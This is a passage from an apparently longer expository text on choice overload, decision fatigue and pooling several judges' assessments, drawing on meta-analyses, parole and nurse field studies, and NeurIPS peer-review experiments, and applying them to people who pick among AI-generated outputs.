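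A satisficer also needs an aspiration level that suits the options on offer, and a new version of a model can make an old level useless. Suppose the selector who accepts any picture scoring at least 60 points switches to the improved image model from the earlier example, whose pictures average 75 with a spread of 5. More than 99% of the pictures now pass, so the selector nearly always takes the first one. The poster is better than before, but the selection gain is close to zero.

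## Choice overload experiments and the meta-analyses of them

Choice overload is the claim that a larger set of options leaves people worse off than a smaller one would have. This is a stronger claim than that people compare only some of their options, since someone who looks at only five of sixteen does no worse than if the tool had shown them five. Most models of choice in economics and psychology rule out choice overload, because a person can always ignore the extra options.

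### Jam, chocolates and essays

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) traces the idea of choice overload to the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, known for the donkey that hesitates between two equally tempting piles of hay. Modern interest began with experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. On two Saturdays, they set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Shoppers who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but 3% of those who came to it used the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

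The coupon covered the whole brand, so the display changed how many jams people saw and could taste, but not how many they could buy. The experiment recorded only whether people bought a jam, so it could not show whether those who bought one after seeing 24 jams found one they liked better.

In a second experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. At the end, 12% of the people with 30 options took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of those with 6.

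Iyengar and Lepper also found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Of the three experiments, only this one scored the quality of a result. But it scored work people did after choosing, so the lower scores may reflect worse choices of topic or less effort on equally good topics.

### An average close to zero

Later attempts to repeat these results often failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upmarket German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found no sign of overload. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of exotic chocolates, and an attempt with jelly beans failed too. Collins argues in *Not the jam study again* that the jam story should now be retired or heavily qualified.

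Scheibehenne and his co-authors then combined all the randomised experiments they could find, published or not. The 50 experiments had 5,036 participants and gave 63 comparisons of a smaller set with a larger one. The smaller sets had 7 options on average and the larger ones 34. They calculated the effect in each comparison as the difference in outcome between the two groups, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. A positive effect means overload, and a negative one means people did better with more options. The original jam experiment has an effect of 0.77 on this scale and the German one 0.02.

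The average of all 63 effects was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. But the effects varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a variance of 0.12 across settings, or a standard deviation of 0.35. If the true effects follow a normal curve, then despite the near-zero average, overload of 0.2 or more occurs in about 30% of settings, and a benefit at least that large occurs in about 26%. Both shares may be too high, because most of the excess variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest effects. The average stayed at zero.

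Across the experiments, expertise or clear prior preferences lowered the choice overload effect by 0.50, so people who knew what they wanted tended to benefit from larger sets. Effects in journal articles were 0.27 higher than those in unpublished work, which suggests that experiments without overload were less likely to be published. More recent experiments also found less overload. The size of the larger set made no detectable difference, nor did the country or whether the choice was real or hypothetical.

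Sales records are also mixed. According to the same review, stores that cut the number of products sometimes sold more, but often sold less or about the same.

### The dispute over the average

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued in a comment in the same issue of the journal that an overall average is uninformative when some conditions produce overload and others produce the opposite. They also argued that finding no general effect of set size doesn't contradict the choice overload hypothesis, since the effect may depend on other factors.

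Chernev's own experiments from 2003 illustrate the first objection. Larger sets had effects of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.47 on people who had not worked out their ideal product, and −0.36, −0.33 and −0.28 on people who had. The six effects average 0.13, which is not close to the effects in either group.

In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) answered that they had originally left such conditions out, but that reviewers, including one of the three critics, had asked them to restore them. They also recalculated the average without the comparisons that a critic might question.

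| Comparisons left out | Number remaining | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.02 |
| People with prior preferences or expertise, or under time pressure | 56 | 0.04 |
| Those, and five others that readers might question | 51 | 0.07 |
| The authors' own experiments | 47 | 0.03 |
| The authors' own experiments, and people with prior preferences or expertise, or under time pressure | 37 | 0.14 |

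Even the highest average, 0.14, has a confidence interval that includes zero. But that doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the averages rise when the data don't include the people least likely to suffer from overload.

The reply's stronger point is that people without clear preferences were the participants in 58 of the 63 comparisons, yet overload was not a reliable result. Lacking clear preferences therefore isn't enough to cause overload, though it may be necessary.

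### Four conditions

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, carried out their own meta-analysis, with 99 effects and 7,202 people. They found that overload depends on four conditions:

- **Difficulty of the decision task:** overload is more likely when the circumstances make choosing harder, for example because people have little time.
- **Complexity of the set:** overload is more likely when the options themselves are hard to compare, for example because none of them is clearly the best.
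- **Uncertainty about preferences:** overload is more likely when people don't know the products or haven't decided what they want.
- **The chooser's goal:** overload is more likely when people mainly want to save effort.

When the analysis included these conditions, the overall effect of larger sets was statistically significant. Chernev and colleagues also found that satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and later switching to another option were equally good measures of overload.

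The 2010 analysis also adjusted for features of the experiments, but mostly those that researchers could code in every study, such as the country and the year. Its baseline was an unpublished American experiment from 2004 in which people without expertise made a real choice from a large set of 30 options. The estimated effect for that experiment was 0.11, which was not significant. Estimates were 0.27 higher for journal articles, so the estimate for the same experiment in a journal would be 0.38. The 99 effects in the 2015 analysis come from 21 articles, whereas 16 of the 29 manuscripts in the 2010 analysis were unpublished. If the 2015 data include a larger share of published work, that alone would make overload look more common.

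The 2010 average depends on which settings researchers happened to test, and it would have been higher if more of them had tested rushed people with vague preferences. The 2015 analysis examines what makes overload more or less likely, which is more useful to someone designing a particular tool. Neither analysis shows how often the conditions that make overload likely occur outside experiments.

Blakeley McShane and Böckenholt reanalysed the 99 effects in 2018. According to Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, the reanalysis again found strong evidence of overload that depends on the four conditions, and suggested that other, still unknown conditions also matter. It used the same data as the original analysis, and Böckenholt worked on both, so it is not an independent confirmation. Zhang and Xu also cite a 2014 analysis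 by Uri Simonsohn and colleagues that found little support for the effect.

### A best number that moves

Zhang and Xu's explanation is that satisfaction rises with the first few options and then falls, with a peak that varies by person and task. Suppose one person is happiest with 8 options and another with 30. An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 may find that the larger set makes the first person less satisfied and the second more satisfied. Two experiments with the same design could therefore get opposite results without either being wrong.

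They tested this by checking how much results disagree among experiments whose two set sizes have similar midpoints. The midpoint of 6 and 24, for example, is 15. The test works because satisfaction hardly changes with set size near a peak.

1. If conditions such as time pressure only make the curve steeper or flatter, experiments near the peak should all find effects close to zero, and those further away should disagree more.
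2. If the conditions move the peak, experiments near it should disagree the most, because some participants are already past their peak and others haven't reached it.
3. If satisfaction only ever rises or only ever falls with set size, the disagreement should not be greatest somewhere in the middle.

The effects varied most at midpoints of 10 to 12 options, where their standard deviation was between 0.96 and 1.74, compared with 0.25 at a midpoint of 5 and about 0.5 at 19. In 16,000 simulated tests without a peak, the method never falsely detected a moving peak.

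But those simulations drew the set sizes at random, while researchers choose theirs. Chernev's first two experiments from 2003 compared 4 options with 16, a midpoint of 10, and he designed them to show opposite effects in different people. Disagreement at that midpoint may partly reflect which researchers used those sizes. Zhang and Xu repeated the analysis leaving out one study at a time and found no notable changes, so no single study explains the pattern. Their evidence makes a moving peak plausible, but it doesn't mean that 10 to 12 is the best number of options to show.

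Larger experiments with more than two set sizes should show a peak more directly. In 2017, Moser and colleagues had 611 people choose from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates on a shopping page and rate their satisfaction with the choice. Average satisfaction was highest between 24 and 50 options, but conventional statistical tests did not establish a peak. If the peak is real, it occurs at many more options than the six jams that sold so well.

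Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, had 240 students rate smaller sets, of 4 to 24 mugs, with 40 students at each of six set sizes. They converted the ratings into probabilities of choosing each mug, with every extra point on the seven-point scale doubling a mug's probability relative to the others. They measured satisfaction as the distance, in bits, between these probabilities and an even split. Four mugs rated 7, 5, 4 and 2 would score 0.8 bits, and four with equal ratings would score zero.

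They report that this measure peaks and closely matches the students' answers to a satisfaction question. But the fall after the peak comes partly from the model's assumption that people can't process more than a certain number of options and are indifferent among the rest. The students also only imagined buying a mug, and they rated their satisfaction by how strongly they agreed that they would have bought their first choice.

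### Satisfaction and the quality of the pick

Selection gain depends on how good the chosen option is. The 2010 meta-analysis covered experiments that measured satisfaction, whether people chose anything, how much they consumed, or how strongly they held to their choice. The closest category to choice quality in the 2015 data is "option selection", meaning the option people took. Few of the experiments fall into it, and a shift toward one kind of option doesn't show that people chose better or worse.

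Satisfaction can fall even when the pick improves. The table compares choosing from four and from sixteen lighthouse pictures in the earlier example, where the pictures' spread and the selector's noise are both 10 points.

| Average, in points | Four pictures | Sixteen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| How much better than average the pick seems | 14.6 | 25.0 |
| How much better than average it is | 7.3 | 12.5 |
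| Disappointment | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| How far it falls short of the best picture in the set | 3.0 | 5.2 |

With sixteen pictures, the selector gets a poster that is 5.2 points better. But they are also more disappointed once they know it well, and the best picture they rejected is better than their choice by a wider margin. If satisfaction depends on whether the poster lives up to expectations, or on regret about the rejected pictures, it may be lower with sixteen. This could explain the chocolate ratings of 5.5 and 6.3, even if people with 30 chocolates picked slightly better ones. Kristin Diehl and Cait Poynor have similarly suggested that large sets raise expectations that the options then fail to meet.

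People who put off choosing lose out. Suppose anyone who gives up on choosing takes the first picture, which gains them nothing on average. Going from four pictures to sixteen multiplies the gain of those who do choose by 1.7, so it leaves people worse off overall only if the share who choose falls by more than that factor, for example from 90% to below 53%. The jam experiment's drop from 30% to 3% would be large enough, but most experiments in the meta-analyses found no such drop.

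The snack and long-sum experiments described in the previous section did score how good the pick was. In both, extra options eventually did little or nothing to improve the average pick, but they didn't make it worse.

Research on information overload, a related idea, also looks at decision quality. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite two 2004 studies, one by Nicholas Lurie and one by Byung-Kwan Lee and Wei-Na Lee, in which people made less informed choices when they faced more information. Researchers in this area measure information more by how many features describe each option, and how much those features vary, than by the number of options. So a person could choose badly among four options if each is complicated enough.

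### The conditions in AI tools

The experiments in the 2010 analysis used products such as jams, pens, holidays and mutual funds, so applying them to AI outputs is an extrapolation, and a large one for image grids. A grid of four pictures is smaller than the average "small" set in those experiments, and people can take in each picture at a glance. The experiments give little reason to expect four pictures to overload anyone, though they are more relevant to a gallery of thirty.

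Choice overload is more likely when the options are long texts. In experiments by Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, where positive effects indicate overload, going from 6 pencils to 30 had an effect of −0.12 when the descriptions covered one feature and 0.81 when they covered six. For MP3 players, the effect was −0.28 with four features and 0.54 with nine. A research report has far more than nine features that matter, including its sources, its reasoning and what it leaves out. Reading four 3,000-word reports takes about 50 minutes at 240 words a minute, so even four options may leave a person short of time. Time pressure produced one of the largest overload effects in the 2010 data, 1.21, but the experiment had only 21 people in that condition.

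Similar samples from one model, with none obviously the best, also form a complex set as the 2015 analysis defines it. Picking the wrong one does little harm, but people may still find the choice unpleasant or keep requesting new drafts. Having to explain the choice could make this worse. Scheibehenne and colleagues report an experiment in which larger sets discouraged people from choosing when they knew they would have to justify their choice. A designer who must defend one of thirty similar logos to a client is in much the same position.

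Uncertainty about preferences, the condition with the most direct support, depends more on the user than on the tool. Someone who asks for a poster with no idea what they want resembles the participants in Chernev's experiments who were worse off with more products, while an art director with a definite composition in mind resembles those who were better off. A tool that shows everyone the same number of pictures would probably suit one of them badly. Grouping the pictures could help the first person, since larger sets lowered satisfaction in an experiment by Cassie Mogilner, Tamar Rudnick and Sheena Iyengar only when the options were not already in categories.

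There is less evidence on goals. Zhang and Xu describe this condition as whether people are choosing a product or just browsing, which is similar to whether they need a finished poster or are looking for ideas. In nearly all the experiments on it, people said whether they would prefer a small set or a large one, which doesn't show how satisfied they would be with either. When Zhang and Xu removed those experiments, only two effects remained.

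A 2008 working paper by Leilei Gao and Itamar Simonson may be closer to how people use AI tools. People who decided whether to buy jelly beans before picking a flavour were more willing to buy when there were 50 flavours than when there were 10, an effect of −0.67. People who picked a flavour first were less willing to buy when there were 50, an effect of 0.22, but with only 43 people in each group, this second result could easily be chance. If the pattern holds, larger sets should cause less trouble for someone who has already decided to use an AI draft than for someone who picks the best draft and then asks whether it is good enough to use.

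## Field records of judgment over long runs of decisions

The formulas so far treat a person's hundredth choice like their first. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse.

Long runs of decisions may change how people choose in three ways, with different effects on what they gain from selection. Their judgment may become noisier, so they contradict their own earlier picks more often and gain less. They may drift toward defaults, such as picking the first picture in the grid or declaring a tie, and these choices can be consistent but add nothing. They may also choose faster, but practice speeds people up too, so this does harm only if the extra time was useful. Most of the field studies look for the drift toward defaults.

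### Eight judges and two meals

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and a morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the meal.

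Danziger and colleagues treat rejection as the default because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Rejections also took less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. The decline in favourable rulings remained after they accounted for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

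Even if tiredness caused the whole decline, the late rulings were not necessarily worse. Nobody knows which prisoners should have been released, and the same decline would appear if judges were too lenient at nine o'clock and about right by noon.

### Case order and the length of a session

The fatigue explanation works only if the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when the prisoners' attorneys arrived, and that the judge decided when to eat without knowing the details of the next case. Two critics interviewed people who took part in the hearings and replied in a letter to the journal. As Glöckner (2016) recounts in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they reported that prisoners without an attorney usually go last in a session and are less likely to win parole. The parole rate would then fall during a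 session even if the judges never tired.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend persisted when they accounted for attorneys. Glöckner points out that they did not say whether the trend stayed as steep.

Glöckner's own objection concerns when judges stop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to put off cases that would end well for the prisoner. In his simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases heading for a favourable ruling would fit, compared with 46% of those heading for a rejection. If 36% of all cases merit a favourable ruling, only about 13% of the cases that fit do. The postponed case opens the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings there.

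Glöckner simulated a judge who makes no errors, hears cases in random order and won't start one that would overrun the session. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 45% at the start of a session to nearly zero. This judge has to guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the size of the file, and the decline disappeared when Glöckner removed that foresight. A drop of about 15 percentage points returned when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and let each ruling correlate slightly with the one before.

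Glöckner accepts that his explanation is partial. It cannot easily account for the high rate of favourable rulings at the start of the day, because judges probably don't carry many cases over from the day before. Danziger and colleagues were willing to share their data, but the people who had given them access did not allow it. The records therefore can't show how much of the decline is due to fatigue.

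### Depletion in the laboratory

Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges were mentally depleted. They drew on a theory that self-control and effortful choice use up a limited resource, which rest and food restore. Experimenters test this theory by giving one group a task that demands self-control and another group an easier version, then comparing how both do on a second demanding task.

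Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested whether exerting self-control makes people do worse on a later task. Across 23 laboratories and 2,142 people, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. With a difference that small, a depleted person does worse than a rested one about 51% of the time. Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran another test with 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 people, and found a difference of 0.06. By comparison, Glöckner calculates that a drop in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations.

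The laboratory results make the resource theory a poor explanation for the parole rulings. They are weaker evidence about a full working day, because participants exert themselves for minutes rather than hours.

### Ballots, cars and forecasts

Elections offer a better comparison than the parole boards, because many people face the same decision after different numbers of earlier ones. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared voters who reached the same contest at different ballot positions because some had more local issues on their ballots. Voters who had faced more decisions before a contest were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. The effect on each voter is modest, but Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions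 in their data would have passed instead of failing.

Danziger and colleagues cite a study that found a similar drift among German customers configuring a new car one feature at a time. The customers were more likely to accept the manufacturer's default later in the sequence, particularly after choosing among many alternatives. If the same happens with AI tools, choosing from a large set of options could also make people's later choices worse.

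Financial analysts' forecasts can be checked against the earnings that companies later publish. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, one of which analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing a fall in judgment accuracy. But analysts may choose which company to deal with first, and if they leave the obscure ones until last, accuracy would fall even without fatigue.

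### Nurses on the telephone

Much of the research concerns health care. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites findings that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that most such studies searched existing records for patterns without first committing to a prediction. Without one, researchers can explain almost any trend over a day as fatigue.

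Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their hypotheses, data rules and analysis before they had access to the records, which covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each patient needed care on a five-level scale. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher, more cautious ratings and would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

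The main comparison uses the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken 4. Both groups took calls from the same queue in a nearly random order. A second comparison uses calls just before and after a break in a busy stretch.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of fatigue (95% interval) |
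|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Odds of the nurse's usual rating | 6,158 | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) |
| End of shift against start | Urgency, in standard deviations | 9,648 | +0.05 (−0.002 to +0.10) |
| Before a break against after | Odds of the nurse's usual rating | 2,779 | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) |
| Before a break against after | Urgency, in standard deviations | 3,794 | −0.04 (−0.10 to +0.02) |

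Andersson and colleagues report that in all four tests the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio overstates the evidence against fatigue, because it depends on the effect sizes they assumed beforehand. For urgency, they put more than two thirds of the prior probability on shifts larger than the whole scale, so the test would favour no effect even if fatigue had a realistic one. If one instead expects shifts of around 0.2 points, the end-of-shift result favours a small fatigue effect by about two to one, though the result around breaks is still evidence against it.

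The intervals rule out anything like the parole result but leave room for an effect of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Nurses didn't consistently speed up either. Calls were very slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start, and very slightly longer before a break than after it.

The same records show how easily a false pattern can arise. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to changes in who calls and to local clinics' opening hours.

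The nurses also had software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady. The study was not designed to measure random error. Noisier nurses would probably have strayed from their usual ratings more often, and the first and third rows don't clearly show this. But two nurses' errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the urgency averages.

### How to look for fatigue in picks among AI outputs

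The parole judges made about 23 decisions a day and the nurses about 21 in a typical shift. People reviewing AI-written code or reports may work at a similar pace, but people picking pictures or labelling pairs of chatbot answers can make hundreds of choices in a day. The nurse results therefore apply better to reviewers than to labellers.

A company that pays people to compare AI outputs could use the design of the nurses' study. It would stagger start times, draw everyone's pairs from one randomly ordered pool, and compare people at the end of a shift with those who have just begun. If the left-right position of each answer is random, a rising share of picks on one side shows that people are defaulting to that side. More ties and shorter decision times are also easy to measure, but neither proves that judgment has got worse.

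Comparing early with late items without this design risks the problem that Glöckner found in the parole data. Fast workers complete more items, so they do a larger share of the late ones, and the late picks would look hurried even if nobody had changed pace.

Extra noise is harder to detect because researchers must show people the same pair twice. Suppose noise equals the spread in quality among the options at the start of the day and is 20% higher at the end. Self-agreement, the share of repeated pairs on which people make the same choice both times, would then fall from 66.7% to 63.4%. To have a 90% chance of detecting that drop, a researcher would need about 4,600 repeated pairs early in the day and another 4,600 late in the day.

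### What a rise in noise would cost: an illustration

None of the studies above measures how fast selector noise grows, so the increases here are assumptions. A selector chooses from four lighthouse pictures at a time all day, and the pictures appear in random order. The pictures have a spread of 10 points, and the selector's noise starts at 10 points and grows steadily.

| Change by the end of the day | Gain per choice, start | Gain per choice, end | Average over the day |
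|---|---|---|---|
| Noise rises by 20% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Noise rises by 50% | 7.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Noise doubles | 7.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Noise stays the same, but the selector takes the first picture one time in five | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

A 50% rise in noise reduces this selector's total gain for the day by about 11%, much the same as defaulting to the first picture on one choice in five by the evening. The percentage lost would be the same with sixteen pictures. Showing seven pictures instead of four would bring the evening gain back to its morning level, provided the extra pictures didn't tire the selector further.

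## Studies of pooling several judges

A tired selector can recover most of the lost gain by averaging their impressions with a colleague's. In the lighthouse example, a 50% rise in noise cut the evening gain from 7.3 points to 5.7. Averaging with an equally tired colleague who makes independent errors brings the gain back to 7.1.

### What averaging removes

Suppose m judges each form an impression of every option. Averaging leaves the option's true quality and any shared bias untouched, because they are the same in every impression. The judges' own errors partly cancel. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of m errors has a variance of m × noise². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves noise²/m. If the shared bias is unrelated to quality, then

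r = spread / √(spread² + shared bias² + noise²/m)

Here "shared bias" is the standard deviation of the bias across options. When a panel tries to apply a common standard, each judge's personal taste counts as part of the noise.

The table uses a quality spread of 10 points and noise of 10 points. In the last two columns, the shared bias is 5 points, so its variance is a quarter of the variance in quality.

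| Judges | r, no shared bias | Gain from four pictures | r, with shared bias | Gain from four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.67 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 8.4 | 0.76 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 8.9 | 0.79 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 9.8 | 0.86 | 8.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 10.3 | 0.89 | 9.2 |

Pooling three judges closes about half the gap between one judge and a perfect one. With the shared bias, even an unlimited panel does no better than one unbiased judge whose noise is half the spread.

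### Spearman–Brown and the jury theorem

Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula in 1910 for how reliability grows with repeated measurement. If the impressions of two judges correlate at ρ, the average of m judges correlates with the average of m similar judges at

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When noise equals the spread and the judges share no bias, ρ is 0.5 and the formula gives nine judges a combined reliability of 0.90. Judgment accuracy is the square root of that, 0.95, as in the table. The formula can fit real data closely. The scores of Tiwari's nine raters correlated at 0.967 on average, so the formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for their combined score, which matches the paper's figure.

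But the formula counts any bias the judges share as quality, so a highly reliable panel may still be consistently wrong. In the biased example, ρ rises to 0.56 and the formula implies an r of 0.96 for nine judges, but their true r is 0.86.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote is right more often than a single judge if each judge independently picks the better of two options with the same probability above one half. The majority's success rate approaches 100% as the panel grows. Judges who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 65% of the time in a panel of three, 73% in a panel of nine and 98% in a panel of 101. If the probability is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. Nine judges who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 27% of the time.

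Both results need the judges' errors to be independent once the options are fixed. Their verdicts should still tend to agree, since all the judges respond to quality. The theorem fails when some feature misleads many judges at once. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth, where the worse draft is longer and looks better researched. One judge is then right 75% of the time overall, and a majority of nine is right 89% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise accuracy much above 90%, because larger panels are more likely to choose the worse draft on the misleading pairs.

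Voting also discards how strongly each judge prefers an option. If two options are one just-noticeable difference apart, three judges pick the better one 84% of the time by majority vote and 88% of the time by averaging their impressions.

### More judges or more options

Suppose a team is limited to 48 looks, where one look is one person judging one picture. It can spread them over many pictures or have several people judge each of a few. The table shows the average gain in points when pictures have a spread of 10.

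| Pictures × judges | Noise 10 | Noise 20 | Noise 10, shared bias 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 1 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 24 × 2 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| 16 × 3 | 15.3 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| 12 × 4 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| 8 × 6 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 × 12 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Using more than three judges per picture is never worthwhile here. The best panel is larger when judgment is noisier and smaller when judges share a bias, because extra judges can't remove that bias. The calculation assumes new pictures cost nothing to make. If the team has only four pictures, adding judges is the only way to raise the gain.

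Dividing the looks evenly is also inefficient. If one person looks at each of 24 pictures once and other people then give that person's top six four more looks each, the same 48 looks yield about 17 points. Goldberger and Rudi similarly direct evaluations to where uncertainty about items near the cutoff is likely to cause the largest loss. Their method can therefore choose an evaluation that can't change the current selection by itself but helps determine what to evaluate next.

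The case for a panel is much stronger when judges sometimes make gross errors. Suppose, as before, that any option has a 1% chance of completely fooling a judge. One person looking at 48 pictures then gains about 10 points instead of 15.8. Three people looking at the same 16 pictures and taking the middle of their three impressions still gain more than 14, because an option has to fool two of them to win. This protection disappears if the same option fools all three, as a fluent report with an invented source might.

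### Groups that choose among their own ideas

Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, studied groups that both produce options and choose among them. They argue that the quality of a group's best idea depends on how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how much they vary in quality and how accurately the group judges them. The last three correspond to the average option, the spread and judgment accuracy in the selection-gain model.

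In one experiment, 44 students worked in groups of four on ideas for new products. Under one arrangement they worked together for 30 minutes, and under the other they worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Outside judges rated the ideas, so the researchers could compare each group's own ranking with an independent standard. When members started alone, groups produced more ideas and better ones on average, and they were better at recognising which of their ideas were good.

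This fits the importance of independent errors, since people who have already formed their own view are less likely to adopt someone else's. But eleven groups is a small sample, and the students were ranking ideas they had just produced. Working alone may also have improved their judgment in other ways, for example by leaving them less attached to the first idea anyone mentioned. Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe reported in 2006 that people choosing from their own ideas did no better than chance, whether they had worked together or alone.

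### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee had several reviewers and an area chair, who oversaw the reviews and recommended a decision. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

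| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 2021 disagreement rate counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%. On 24 papers, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous decision can depend on who is on the committee.

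The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. Choosing at random would have produced an overlap of about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Someone picking a single winner from many good AI outputs faces the same difficulty.

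Cortes and Lawrence also adjusted the scores for lenient and harsh reviewers, then split the remaining variance into a part that reviewers of the same paper share (1.28) and a part particular to each reviewer (1.27). With that split, two reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence treat this figure as a prediction for whole committees and note that it is close to the observed 0.55. But a committee averages at least three reviewers, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.50 between individuals implies 0.75 between committees of three.

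The 0.55 figure implies a correlation of only 0.29 between individual reviewers on different committees, so the noise in one review has 2.45 times the variance of quality. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses that ratio to simulate the conference. Its simulated committees repeat 50.5% of one another's acceptances, close to the actual rate, while Cortes and Lawrence's simulation gives about 63%. With that much noise, one reviewer's score has a correlation of 0.54 with the judgment that reviewers share, and three reviewers' combined score has a correlation of 0.74.

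Reviewers on one committee may have agreed more than their independent opinions warranted because they discussed the papers. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that panel members at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, put a pair of proposals in the same order 63% to 71% of the time after discussing and rescoring them, more often than before. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between separate committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion. If discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, agreement between the separate committees should have risen more.

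Adding reviewers improves selection slowly. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, using eight reviews instead of three raises the chance of acceptance for a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% from 74% to 90%, but takes 16 hours per paper instead of six. For papers in the top 0.5%, the chance of a talk or special mention rises only from 37% to 43%, because the chairs who make that choice add noise. Choosing by average score alone would have made about a quarter of those selections repeatable, compared with a tenth when the chairs chose. One person's final say can therefore undo much of what a panel gained, although the chairs also considered how widely a paper would interest people, which the scores may not capture.

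Later evidence is indirect. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement is 20% to 25%, with no reliable sign that it grew as submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement instead of the measured 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably somewhat low.

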